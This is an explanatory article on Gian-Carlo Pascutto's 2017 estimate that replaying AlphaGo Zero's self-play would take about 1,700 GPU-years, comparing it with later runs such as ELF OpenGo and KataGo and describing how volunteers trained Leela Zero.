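# Gian-Carlo Pascutto's 2017 estimate that reproducing AlphaGo Zero would take 1,700 years

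## How AlphaGo Zero was trained and what DeepMind did not release

The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto wrote in the README of Leela Zero, his open-source program that plays the board game Go, that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network weights would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware. Weights are the learned numbers that hold all of a neural network's skill. Pascutto's program was complete except for these weights.

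AlphaGo Zero is a Go program from DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They can capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. Search methods that succeeded in chess failed in Go because a player may have more than 300 moves to choose from and games typically run to hundreds of moves, according to *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes Facebook's own copy of the DeepMind system. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, learned from human games and in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, according to Silver and Hassabis (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero*, the company's announcement of 18 October.

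### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the research paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues behind the announcement, describes the system in detail. AlphaGo Zero is built around one neural network. Its input is the current board position, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability for each of the 362 conceivable moves (361 points and a pass) and a prediction of who will win. The network's weights are random at the start, so both outputs are initially useless.

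The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves under the network's guidance. The search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position $s$ and walks down the tree of moves examined so far, always taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

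Here $Q$ is the average predicted result of the simulations that have gone through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $k$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as $N$ increases. So the search starts with the moves the network favors and shifts toward those with high average predicted results. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the predicted result in the average for every move along the path. After 1,600 simulations, the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities. Those simulations took about 0.4 seconds on DeepMind's hardware.

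The move probabilities from the search usually lead to much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities. The method depends on this improvement because the network is trained to imitate the search's output.

The program produces training data through self-play, playing both sides of each game. For the first 30 moves, it picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them, which adds variety. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the next move, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search occasionally tries an unlikely move. The program resigns lost games to save computing time. DeepMind turned resignation off in a tenth of the games to check that fewer than 5% of resigned games were still winnable. For every position, the program stores the search's move probabilities and the game's eventual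 winner.

Meanwhile other machines retrain the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, in batches of 2,048. Each step changes the weights $\theta$ so as to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the gap between the actual winner $z$ (+1 or −1) and the predicted winner $v$. The second is small when the network's move probabilities $p$ match the search's probabilities $\pi$. The third discourages large weights.

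Every 1,000 training steps, the current network becomes a candidate. It plays 400 games against the best network so far, again with 1,600 simulations a move, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50% to avoid selecting on noise. When two networks are equally strong, the number of games one wins out of 400 has a standard deviation of 10, so an equally strong candidate would win more than 220 about one time in fifty. The winner generates the next self-play games for training, in rounds of 25,000.

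### What one evaluation costs

Nearly every simulation requires a new network evaluation, so the amount of computation in the loop depends on the network's size. AlphaGo Zero's network is a stack of blocks, each with two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes new values for every point of the board from the old values at that point and its eight neighbours. Each point has many values, one per channel. The network's depth is the number of blocks and its width is the number of channels, so "40x256" means 40 blocks of 256 channels.

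Each channel in a layer takes input from every channel in the layer below, so doubling the channels quadruples the work, while doubling the blocks only doubles it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper on a later Go program called KataGo, uses the rule of thumb that evaluating a position with a network of $b$ blocks and $c$ channels takes work roughly proportional to $b \times c^2$. Wu calls the measure crude, and it deliberately ignores differences in hardware and engineering. For a 40x256 network, multiplying 40 blocks by two layers per block, nine points per neighbourhood, 256 × 256 pairs of channels and 361 points on the board gives roughly 17 billion multiplications to evaluate one position.

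Álvaro Begué applied the same rule in a reply to Pascutto (2017) in *Zero performance*, a thread on the computer-go mailing list. Begué suggested starting with 20 blocks and 128 channels, half as many of each, which would cut the computation by a factor of 8.

This arithmetic runs fast on GPUs, which are graphics cards anyone can buy, and on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. DeepMind had access to many TPUs.

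### The two runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20x256 | 40x256 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Duration | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Training batches | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

By these figures, the first run finished about 19 games a second and the second about 8. If computation grows in proportion to the number of blocks, a network with twice as many blocks would play at half the speed on the same hardware, which is close to the difference between the runs. So the two runs probably had a similar amount of hardware for self-play, though Silver and colleagues do not give the amount for either.

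AlphaGo Zero's first run overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. After 72 hours, DeepMind staged a match between them under the conditions of the Seoul games, with two hours of thinking time per side. AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with 4 TPUs, and AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines. The second run faced AlphaGo Master, a much stronger opponent that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games.

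Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the results between the players. In the usual form, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 200 rating points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, had a rating of 3,144. AlphaGo Lee had 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and the 40-block AlphaGo Zero 5,185. At that 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win 87 games in 100, and it won 89. When the same AlphaGo Zero played its network's most probable move without tree search, its rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower.

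Elo ratings from self-play can be inflated, because a network can gain points by beating its immediate predecessor without getting better against anyone else. Tian and colleagues found such inflation in their own training run. Silver and colleagues knew of the problem and tied their scale to AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They report no games between AlphaGo Zero and a human, so the evidence that it was superhuman, meaning able to beat the best professionals reliably in even games, comes from its results against older versions. That evidence is hard to doubt, given margins like 100–0 over a program that had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1.

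AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, after much subtler ideas. A ladder is a long forced capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn to read it early.

### What DeepMind published and what it kept

The paper describes the network layer by layer, the search formula, the training objective and the rule for replacing the best network, in enough detail for an outsider to write the program. DeepMind included a set of AlphaGo Zero's games to download with its announcement, but it did not release the source code or the weights. The paper's data availability statement lists only two collections of human games, which DeepMind had used for comparison, and not the 29 million self-play games.

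DeepMind also left out some smaller settings. For example, Tian and colleagues had to choose their own value for the constant that balances exploration in the search, and could not tell whether one of the rules for self-play also applied to the training data. Anyone reproducing the system would have to run some experiments to fill such gaps, but the job looked hopeless for other reasons.

A more serious omission, for anyone estimating the cost, was the number of machines that played the self-play games. The 4 TPUs the paper mentions were for playing matches, and the 64 GPU workers retrained the network. Tian and colleagues therefore concluded that the total cost of AlphaGo Zero was unknown, and they guessed that self-play was the most expensive part. Pascutto ran into the same problem two days after the announcement, when he asked the mailing list what hardware each self-play worker used.

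The weights matter more than the code because running a trained network takes much less computation than training one. Based on the published design, the 40-block network has about 46 million weights, which would fit in a file of less than 200 megabytes. Pascutto wrote in the README that anyone with that file could load it into Leela Zero and, using a top-of-the-line GPU instead of TPUs, have an engine far stronger than the best humans. Without the file, the only way to get the same weights is to play millions of games with 1,600 simulations per move. The README's 1,700 years is how long that would take on a single machine, and Pascutto used the same page to recruit volunteers to share the work.

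Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) write in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* that replication would be several orders of magnitude cheaper with the source code and final weights. They defend DeepMind's right to keep commercially valuable work private and argue that an independent rebuild is stronger confirmation than rerunning the original code would have been. They also write that DeepMind withheld the network architecture, but this is not true of AlphaGo Zero.

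DeepMind later published a reimplementation of AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi, in its OpenSpiel collection. Birchfield points to it in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*, a post on a computer-chess forum. According to *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original AlphaZero program is still not public, so researchers who want to compare their work with it must use someone else's version or write their own.

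### Gian-Carlo Pascutto

In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), Pascutto recalls writing the first version of his chess engine Sjeng as a school project. A commercial successor, Deep Sjeng, won two world championships. He turned to Go after the French researcher Rémi Coulom published Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and Pascutto's program Leela took silver and bronze medals at the 2008 Computer Olympiad. He was a weak Go player, at about 15 to 20 kyu, a beginner's grade, and by 2018 he had not played for almost 20 years. He did not see this as a handicap, and described his work on game programs as mostly a hobby. On *Leela*, the public page for that program's source code, he writes under the user name gcp that he then lost interest in Go for several years, until neural networks revived his interest and he added one, trained on human games, to Leela. When the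 AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, he did "some maths on the computing power" needed to repeat it, and started Leela Zero from Leela's code.

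## How the 1,700 years were calculated and how the figure compares with other training runs

Pascutto worked out the figure in an email to the computer-go mailing list on 20 October 2017. He had rebuilt AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network from the published description and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, then one of the fastest consumer graphics cards. The card evaluated 2,000 batches of 8 positions in 93 seconds, or about 172 positions a second.

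The rest is multiplication. For the 1,600 evaluations behind each move, the card needs 200 batches, or 9.3 seconds. Pascutto did not know how long the self-play games were and guessed 200 moves. DeepMind's 40-day run had produced 29 million games, which gives

$$9.3\ \text{s} \times 200 \times 29{,}000{,}000 \approx 5.4 \times 10^{10}\ \text{s} \approx 1{,}709\ \text{years}$$

His first estimate had been 7 years. The AlphaGo Zero paper mentions 64 GPUs, and 64 GPUs running for 40 days do as much work as one GPU running for 2,560 days, or 7 years. But those GPUs only retrained the network and played none of the games. Pascutto asked the list to tell him that he had "missed a factor of 100 or more somewhere".

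### The hardware behind DeepMind's run

DeepMind's search took 0.4 seconds a move. At that speed, 29 million games of 200 moves take about 74 years of machine time, so DeepMind would have needed about 670 machines playing at once to finish in 40 days. The true number was probably higher, because Tian and colleagues take the 0.4 seconds to be the speed of the 20-block network, and a 40-block network needs about twice as long. If so, the run needed about 1,340 machines, each about 12 times as fast as Pascutto's card.

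Sorin Gherman replied on the list that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, and linked to a Reddit comment. Pascutto found this much more plausible than 64 GPUs. Thousands of TPUs would also explain the $25 million cost figure he had seen attributed to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. But the comment was weak confirmation, because the commenter seemed to have done the same arithmetic as Pascutto.

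Better evidence comes from *AlphaGo Zero: An Analysis*, a post on the blog Modern Descartes, which applies the same reasoning to DeepMind's shorter run. Five million games of 250 moves, at 0.4 seconds a move, take about 6,000 days of computing. DeepMind finished in three days, so it must have used about 2,000 TPUs, a number that Aja Huang of DeepMind confirmed, according to the post. If the 40-day run used the same 2,000 TPUs, it took about 220 years of TPU time, and a card 12 times slower would need about 2,500 years. That is higher than Pascutto's figure but of the same order of magnitude.

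### What the calculation assumes

An error in any term changes the estimate by the same percentage. Games of 250 moves would raise it to about 2,100 years. But AlphaGo Zero resigned lost games, which shortens them, and an average of 140 moves would lower the estimate to about 1,200 years. A search also reaches some positions by more than one route and can reuse the stored evaluation. Wu deducts 20% for this when estimating the computation used in Facebook's run.

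Pascutto's estimate left out the time needed to retrain the network. David Fotland, who was planning a commercial Go program, asked whether it was safe to ignore this time, so Pascutto measured it. His card could train on 128 positions a second, so DeepMind's 1,000 steps between one candidate network and the next would take about 4.5 hours. All 3.1 million steps would take about 19 months, which hardly matters next to 1,700 years. The test matches would take longer, at 8.5 days for each 400-game match. DeepMind's schedule allowed for about 3,100 candidates, so the matches would add some 70 years, or 4%, although Pascutto pointed out that a match can stop early once the result is clear.

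A more doubtful assumption is that the software would not get faster. A GPU evaluates more positions per second when it receives them in larger batches. Tian and colleagues found that speed on their cards rose almost in proportion to batch size up to 16, and more slowly up to 128. A single search has trouble filling such a batch, but a program that plays many games at once can combine their positions. Pascutto's measurement used batches of 8, so it left out the gain from larger ones.

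Pascutto also assumed the full 40-block network for all 29 million games. That is correct for repeating DeepMind's run but not necessary for a strong program, and most of the replies were about this. Begué suggested using the smaller network, which needs an eighth of the computation, and starting on a 9 by 9 board, where games are shorter. Pascutto agreed about the network and added that 400 simulations per move would probably be enough instead of 1,600. Together, the smaller network and fewer simulations cut the computation by a factor of 32, which reduces the estimate to about 53 years on one card.

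With these shortcuts, Pascutto thought, ten people could "probably get some results in a few months". Ten cards would still have needed more than five years to play all 29 million games, so he must have expected useful results from a small fraction of them. He did not know how much the shortcuts would weaken the program's play. Games played by a small network could later train a larger one, so volunteers could start with a small network without wasting their work.

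Fotland had a more modest goal for his own program: 7 dan, a high amateur grade, after six months on two GPUs. He estimated that half of DeepMind's training time would be enough for professional strength. He planned to begin with human games, and expected a speedup of 5 to 10 times from network changes he had found in earlier experiments. He also thought that Pascutto should halve his figure, because DeepMind had used the 20-block network in its comparisons. Pascutto answered that the final rating belonged to the 40-block network. Fotland otherwise considered the calculation reasonable, and nobody in the thread found the missing factor of 100 in the arithmetic.

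### One card, 80 volunteers and the README

In the same email, Pascutto divided the card's 1,700 years of work among volunteers. He expected about 10 people to join, or 80 with a lot of luck, based on the numbers for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. With one such card each, 10 people would need 170 years and 80 would need about 20.

In the README of Leela Zero, Pascutto shortened this to "about 1700 years on commodity hardware". He left out that the figure assumes a single card, so a reader can easily take it as a forecast for the whole project. He then adds that people working together, especially if they start on a smaller scale, will need less than 1,700 years to get a good network. This was a very safe claim, since by the estimate in his email even ten volunteers would have needed only a tenth of the time, and "a good network" can be much weaker than AlphaGo Zero's and take much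 less computation to train.

Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*, published about four months after the volunteers started, describes 1,700 years as Pascutto's first estimate of how long his own hardware would take to reach a level similar to AlphaGo Zero's. The article correctly ties the figure to one person's hardware, but Pascutto's first estimate was 7 years. He calculated 1,700 years as the time needed to replay all of DeepMind's games, whether or not reaching the same level takes that many.

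Pascutto also told the newspaper that AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, had used about 5,000 specialized chips (TPUs), each equivalent to about four high-end graphics cards. From this he guessed that the volunteers were several hundred times slower, which would put their combined output at no more than that of about a hundred such cards. In the October thread, however, he had rated a TPU at no more than about one graphics card, so any conversion between the two is very uncertain.

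### What later runs cost

Later projects trained similar networks and reported their hardware, so the estimate can be checked against them. The usual unit is the GPU-year, the work one graphics card does in a year. That amount varies by card, so a year on a V100, a data-centre card from the chipmaker NVIDIA, equals several years on Pascutto's GTX 1080 Ti.

| Run | Network | Simulations per move | Cost |
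|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's second run, as estimated by Pascutto | 40x256 | 1,600 | 1,700 GTX 1080 Ti years |
| AlphaZero | 20x256 | 800 | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 20x256 | 1,600 | about 74 V100 years |
| KataGo, June 2019 | 6x96, growing to 20x256 | 100 to 1,000 | about 1.4 V100 years |

The compute figures for the last three runs are Wu's. AlphaZero had half as many blocks as the large AlphaGo Zero network and used half as many simulations per move, so each move took about a quarter of the computation. DeepMind also dropped the test matches and let every new network play immediately. Tian and colleagues trained small networks for 12 hours with each procedure, and the one trained the AlphaZero way won 100–0. They think this is because AlphaGo Zero's procedure repeatedly makes the machines stop and wait for one another.

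ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy, is a better test of Pascutto's figure because it ran on GPUs and kept the 1,600 simulations. Wu's 74 GPU-years end at the network that Facebook chose as its final one. The whole run took 16 days on 2,000 cards, or about 88 GPU-years, and produced about 20 million games. As a rough calculation, doubling the blocks doubles the cost, and playing 29 million games raises it by another 45%:

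$$88 \times 2 \times \frac{29}{20} \approx 255\ \text{GPU-years}$$

This is about a seventh of Pascutto's 1,700 years, mostly because ELF played moves faster. Each of its cards played about one move a second with 20 blocks, which would be one move every two seconds with 40 blocks. Pascutto's card took 9.3 seconds. The V100 is a faster card, but software also helped. Tian and colleagues ran 32 self-play processes on each GPU to fill large batches, and stored numbers at half the usual precision, which speeds up the arithmetic. They expected comparable speed from consumer cards with the same specialized circuits, such as the RTX 2060.

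That accounts for a factor of almost 5. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from the length of the games. At one move a second, ELF's cards could have played only about 140 moves per game, compared with the 200 that Pascutto had guessed. His calculation was therefore reasonable for the card and software he had, and even with better versions of both, the run would still have taken some 250 GPU-years.

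### How KataGo cut the cost

The larger reductions in computation came from changing the method. KataGo overtook ELF's final network after 19 days on an average of 26 to 27 V100s, with only 4.2 million self-play games. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both programs used 1,600 simulations a move. KataGo's training took 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's total. Wu also estimates, from much rougher data, that KataGo was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero.

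To find out where the savings came from, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days, each with one technique removed, and calculated how much more training they needed to reach the same rating.

| Technique | What it does | Training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also learns to predict who will own each point of the board, and the final score | 1.65 times |
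| Global pooling | Some layers combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The network receives ready-made facts, for example which stones a ladder would capture | 1.55 times |
| Varied search length | Most moves get a short search and a quarter get a long one | 1.37 times |
| Reply prediction | The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
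| Forced exploration with pruning | The search has to try unlikely moves, and the program removes the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25 times |

Several of these techniques address a shortage of game results. A game of Go lasts hundreds of moves but has only one result, so the network gets many examples of good moves and few of who wins. Short searches reduce the computation each game takes, so the program can play more games and learn from more results. KataGo uses long searches for a quarter of the moves and learns move choice only from those. After the first two days of training, the limits were 1,000 simulations for a long search and 200 for a short one. That averages 400 per move, the number Pascutto had suggested on the mailing list.

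The ownership targets let the network learn more from each game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone does not show where the mistake was, but the final owner of every point does. Global pooling lets information cross the board without passing through many convolutional layers, which helps because a fight in one corner can depend on stones in another.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu suspects this is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended. Part of the remaining gap to 50 probably comes from growing the network during training, which Pascutto had proposed. KataGo began with 6 blocks and 96 channels, where an evaluation takes about 1/24 of the computation needed at 20x256, and switched to the full size only after seven and a half days. Wu attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and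 implementation.

In Go Magic's 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains why AlphaGo Zero's training left so much room to reduce computation. DeepMind had deliberately kept its method plain to show that it worked without game-specific improvements. Pascutto's estimate was therefore for a research demonstration that nobody had tried to make efficient.

KataGo's next run, from December 2019 to June 2020, passed the 2019 result with even less computation, taking under two weeks on 28 GPUs, or about one GPU-year. KataGo's project page includes a very rough guess that one of Leela Zero's late networks would score between 1,250 and 1,450 on this run's rating scale. KataGo crossed that range between about day 35 and day 65, after roughly 3 to 7 GPU-years.

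### What self-play training costs in 2026

Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (May 2026), he says that what took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. He gives much of the credit to AI models that write the code. In *AutoGo*, the project's published code, Jang describes a cluster of four GPU machines on which Anthropic's Claude runs the experiments. His best network wins 77% of its games against a KataGo network from 2026.

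Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go network from random weights without tree search. They used seven RTX 2080 Ti cards for five months, or about 3 GPU-years, but the network did not reach superhuman strength. It reached amateur 5 dan on an online server, also playing without search. One of the seven cards played games while the other six trained the network. In Pascutto's calculation, playing games took almost all of the computation because every move needed 1,600 evaluations. Training without search avoids most of that computation, but the network no longer has the stronger moves from search that AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate.

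In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) kept the search and trained a chess program from random weights in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. That is 20 GPU-days for 3.25 million games. A Go program of similar quality would take more GPU time, because Go has a larger board and Braun's network was small.

People who want the strongest possible Go program still use far more computing than this. According to KataGo's training site, 1,520 volunteers have contributed more than 106 million self-play games since November 2020, over three times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its 40 days. In August 2026 the project began switching its self-play to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. Its developers found them stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks.

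## How volunteers' computers trained Leela Zero

Pascutto released the first version of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017 and opened the training to volunteers on 10 November. Volunteers needed a computer with a graphics card and a small program called autogtp, which ran in the background. Their computers played the games, which made up nearly all of the work in Pascutto's 1,700-year calculation. He trained the network centrally.

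### One training cycle

According to *leela-zero-server*, the documentation for Leela Zero's server code, Autogtp requests a task from the server and receives either a self-play game or a test-match game, along with settings such as the number of simulations per move. It then downloads the network it needs and plays the game. In self-play, the best network so far plays both sides, with the same kind of added noise as in AlphaGo Zero's games.

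Autogtp then uploads the game and, for every position, the same kind of training data that DeepMind's run used. The server stores the game and the data in a database and sends autogtp another task.

Pascutto trained new networks on the latest 500,000 games, as DeepMind had done. Only someone with the server's password could submit a network. Training centrally was practical because it took much less computing than playing the games.

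When a new network arrived, the server mixed match games against the current best network into the volunteers' tasks. A match was 400 games long by default, but most ended sooner. According to the project's FAQ, a statistical test could stop a match after a few dozen games if the candidate was clearly too weak. A candidate passed if the results showed with 95% confidence that it would win 55% of its games. The server then promoted it automatically, and the volunteers' machines used it for their next self-play games.

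*LZ's progression*, a forum thread by Vargo (2018), lists 11 network promotions between 22 April and 14 May 2018, or one every two days. The first of these networks won 243 of 437 games against its predecessor.

From January 2018, the server also chose the search settings for each task, so Pascutto could change them for everyone without asking hundreds of people to install a new version.

### Why Pascutto started small

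The first network had one block and eight channels. It played random moves, which was enough for the first round of games. Pascutto then used a network with five blocks and 64 channels and increased the size in steps. The compute estimates below use Wu's rule of thumb, $b \times c^2$, where $b$ is the number of blocks and $c$ the number of channels.

| Network | Approximate period of use | Cost of one evaluation, relative to 40x256 |
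|---|---|---|
| 1x8 | 10 November 2017 | 1/40,960 |
| 5x64 | until January 2018 | 1/128 |
| 6x128 | from early 2018 | 1/27 |
| 10x128 | until about April 2018 | 1/16 |
| 15x192 | April to July 2018 | 1/4.7 |
| 20x256 | from summer 2018 | 1/2 |
| 40x256 | by November 2018, until the end | 1 |

In an early version of the project's FAQ, Pascutto called the first run a test of whether the system worked. He wrote that a 20-block network would need 13 times as much computation and would probably improve more slowly at first. The factor of 13 matches a comparison between a network of 20 blocks with 256 filters and one of 6 blocks with 128 filters.

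His caution helped because the early versions had bugs. Aram wrote in *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) that one bug had made progress extremely slow over the first 800,000 games. Pascutto's card would have needed 47 years to play that many games with a 40x256 network and 1,600 simulations per move. With a 5x64 network, the arithmetic for the same games would take less than five months. The project's version history, *Releases*, mentions other bugs from the first month, one that weakened the program's endgame and another that mostly hurt White. Wu estimates that bugs slowed learning during the first 10 to 15% of the run.

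Some self-play games ended after two moves. If Black happened to pass on the first move, White could pass too and win, because White gets 7.5 points as compensation for moving second. According to the FAQ, this was a normal result of the randomness in self-play, not a fault.

In practice, small networks saved less than the table suggests. On 21 November 2017, kityanhem reported in *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* that 288 clients (running copies of autogtp) were producing 2,383 games an hour, or one game per client about every seven minutes. Pascutto's card would have needed 31 minutes for a game with the full 40x256 network. So the average client running a tiny network was only about four times as fast as a top consumer card would have been running the full one. Many volunteers had slower cards, and a small network also leaves much of a GPU idle.

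Another measurement avoids the difference in hardware. In hydrogenpi7's thread *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo*, Vargo compared two networks on the same pair of GTX 1080 Ti cards in November 2018. The 15x192 network completed 1,510 search steps a second and the 40x256 network completed 520. The smaller network was 2.9 times as fast, while the rule predicts 4.7 times.

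### How the network grew

Small networks eventually stop improving, however many games they learn from. They have fewer weights to store what they learn and fewer layers to carry information across the board. Each convolutional layer passes information one point further, and the 5x64 network had 11. That was enough for information from both edges to reach the centre, as Pascutto pointed out when a user asked whether it could travel only five points. But it left few layers for working out how distant stones affected each other.

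As Pascutto had proposed, each larger network learned from the games already on the server, while volunteers kept playing games with the old one. Wu later used the same procedure for KataGo and switched to the larger network once its predictions were as good as the smaller one's.

The project also reused weights with a technique called net2net, which copies a trained network into a larger one and sets the additional weights so that the larger network initially gives the same outputs. Training then continues on the larger network. According to the *Leela Zero progress thread* on the Online Go Server forum, the move to 20 blocks brought no immediate gain in strength, but two networks trained with net2net were then promoted.

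Pascutto considered speed as well as strength when choosing a network. A larger network evaluates each position more accurately but examines fewer positions in the same time. Around April 2018, a user in a Leela Zero forum thread wrote that the 20x256 candidates were much stronger than the 10x128 networks at equal numbers of simulations, but not at equal thinking time. The project moved to 15x192 instead, which requires 42% as much computation as 20x256 and, according to the same user, performed about as well as the earlier 20x256 attempts.

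There was a similar wait for 40-block networks. Pascutto had put the games and networks in the public domain, so other people could train on them, and a user called bjiyxo produced an unofficial 40x256 network before the project adopted that size. While 20x256 was still the official size, the project planned to have a 40-block network generate some of the games used to train the 20-block networks.

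### Search settings and faster code

Pascutto started with a smaller network, as he had suggested in October 2017, but did not cut the search to 400 simulations per move. According to the FAQ, this was partly because an untrained network rates all moves about equally, so the search spends roughly its first 360 simulations trying every move once. It needs two or three times that number to look further ahead at even a few moves. Someone who had run a similar experiment on a 7 by 7 board had also found that going from 1,000 to 2,000 simulations helped late in training. Pascutto called his choice a best guess because finding the right number would have meant repeating the whole run several times.

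The default rose to DeepMind's 1,600 simulations per move on 7 December 2017, and the FAQ later gave 3,200. If the later limit counted visits, as the server's default for matches did, it included simulations carried over from the search for the previous move, so the computation per move would have less than doubled. The December version also let programs resign in some games, which saved the computation for the remaining moves.

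Most of the other savings came from better code. In November 2017, Pascutto removed a bottleneck in the processor that had slowed small networks. According to release notes reposted in October 2018 (tchan001, 2018, *Leela Zero 0.16 + AutoGTP v17 released*), version 0.16 computed convolutions faster, added arithmetic at half the usual precision, and recognized opening positions that are mirror images or rotations of one another.

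Vargo's measurement works out to 260 search steps a second per card at 40x256, compared with the 172 evaluations a second that Pascutto measured on the same model of card in October 2017. At Vargo's speed, the 1,700 years would shrink to about 1,100. This slightly overstates the gain, because some search steps reuse a stored evaluation.

Leela Zero's largest omission was batching. Pascutto's estimate assumed that the card would evaluate positions in batches of 8, but Leela Zero only introduced batching, including for self-play, in version 0.17, released in April 2019. Until then, volunteers could partly compensate by running several games at once on one card. Version 0.17 also added support for the specialized circuits on newer NVIDIA cards.

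### How many people took part

Pascutto had expected about 10 people to join, but soon after the start he wrote in the FAQ that 600 were running the client. He told the European Go Federation in May 2018 that the number was generally over 500. Shine reported in spring 2018 that about 500 people connected each day and that the number connected at any moment had never fallen below 200.

These figures give a rough range for the machine time. Over the 195 days from 10 November 2017 to the interview on 24 May 2018, 200 machines running all the time would total about 107 machine-years, and 500 would total about 267. If turnout stayed the same, which is uncertain, the totals by mid-December 2019 would be about 420 and 1,050. The upper figures are probably too high even for the first period, because they would require everyone who connected during a day to stay connected for all 24 hours.

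A machine-year here also differs from a year on Pascutto's GTX 1080 Ti. Nobody measured the volunteers' hardware. Leela Zero's README linked to instructions for using free trials of V100 cards from Google and Microsoft, while other people had old graphics cards. Vargo ran four clients on one computer, so the number of clients does not equal the number of machines.

Wu's comparison with KataGo suggests that the volunteers' self-play took very roughly 14 V100 years, ten times KataGo's 1.4, by the time their networks reached KataGo's level. This excludes the games they played with Facebook's networks. Hundreds of machine-years went into those results, so a typical volunteer's machine must have done only a small fraction of the work of a V100 running efficiently around the clock.

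Early forecasts by volunteers overlooked the extra computation that larger networks need. Kityanhem calculated that 2,000 clients could play 200,000 games a day and match AlphaGo Zero in 150 days. That would have produced 30 million games, about as many as DeepMind's, but the daily rate was based on the speed of the first small network. AlphaGo Zero's network needs 128 times as much arithmetic for each evaluation.

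The *Leela Zero progress thread* gives a count of 11.4 million self-play games at some point after the move to 20 blocks. That was about 39% as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its 40-day run, and most of the volunteers' networks had been much smaller. The final total was higher because the run continued after this count.

### Games from Facebook's network

In early May 2018, the project began using a network from Facebook's ELF OpenGo. According to Facebook AI (2019), this network was an early prototype that had beaten four leading professionals 20–0. Facebook had copied DeepMind's design closely enough for the network to run in Leela Zero's engine, so volunteers' computers could generate self-play games with it and upload them like any others. By 9 May, Vargo was wondering whether the ELF games explained some of the recent progress.

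The ELF games probably helped Leela Zero learn, because a search guided by a stronger network finds better moves to imitate. At the time, ELF was winning about 94% of its games against Leela Zero's best network. Wu also thinks the ELF games made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have alone, but did not try to estimate by how much.

From then on, Leela Zero was no longer a pure reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, because part of its skill came from training that Facebook had paid for. It still used no human games, since ELF had also learned only from self-play. Facebook's contribution matters less for the first half-year, because when Pascutto gave his interview on 24 May, ELF games had been part of the training for only about two or three of its 28 weeks.

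The other differences from DeepMind's method were minor. For example, Leela Zero's network has 18 input layers instead of 17. In AlphaGo Zero's design, Black could detect the edge of the board slightly more easily than White, and the extra layer corrects this.

### The end of the run

By December 2019, volunteers had played 500,000 games without producing a better network. Every game in the training window now came from the same network or from failed attempts to replace it. Pascutto said that he had enlarged the window to 750,000 games and lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one last time, in a message reposted on 17 December in *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020?* (Sigaty, 2019). If that did not help, he said, the first training run had "pretty much reached the end", after just over two years.

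Pascutto did not plan a second run. He wrote that Leela Zero had achieved much more than he set out to do, but had taken up a lot of his time, especially in the first year. He suggested that volunteers join a related project such as SAI, and mentioned that the KataGo project was considering its own distributed run.

The last changes had some effect, since another user counted three new networks by 22 December. Pascutto had intended to keep the server running until 31 January 2020, but it ran until 15 February 2021. By then, KataGo's own training run on volunteers' computers had begun.

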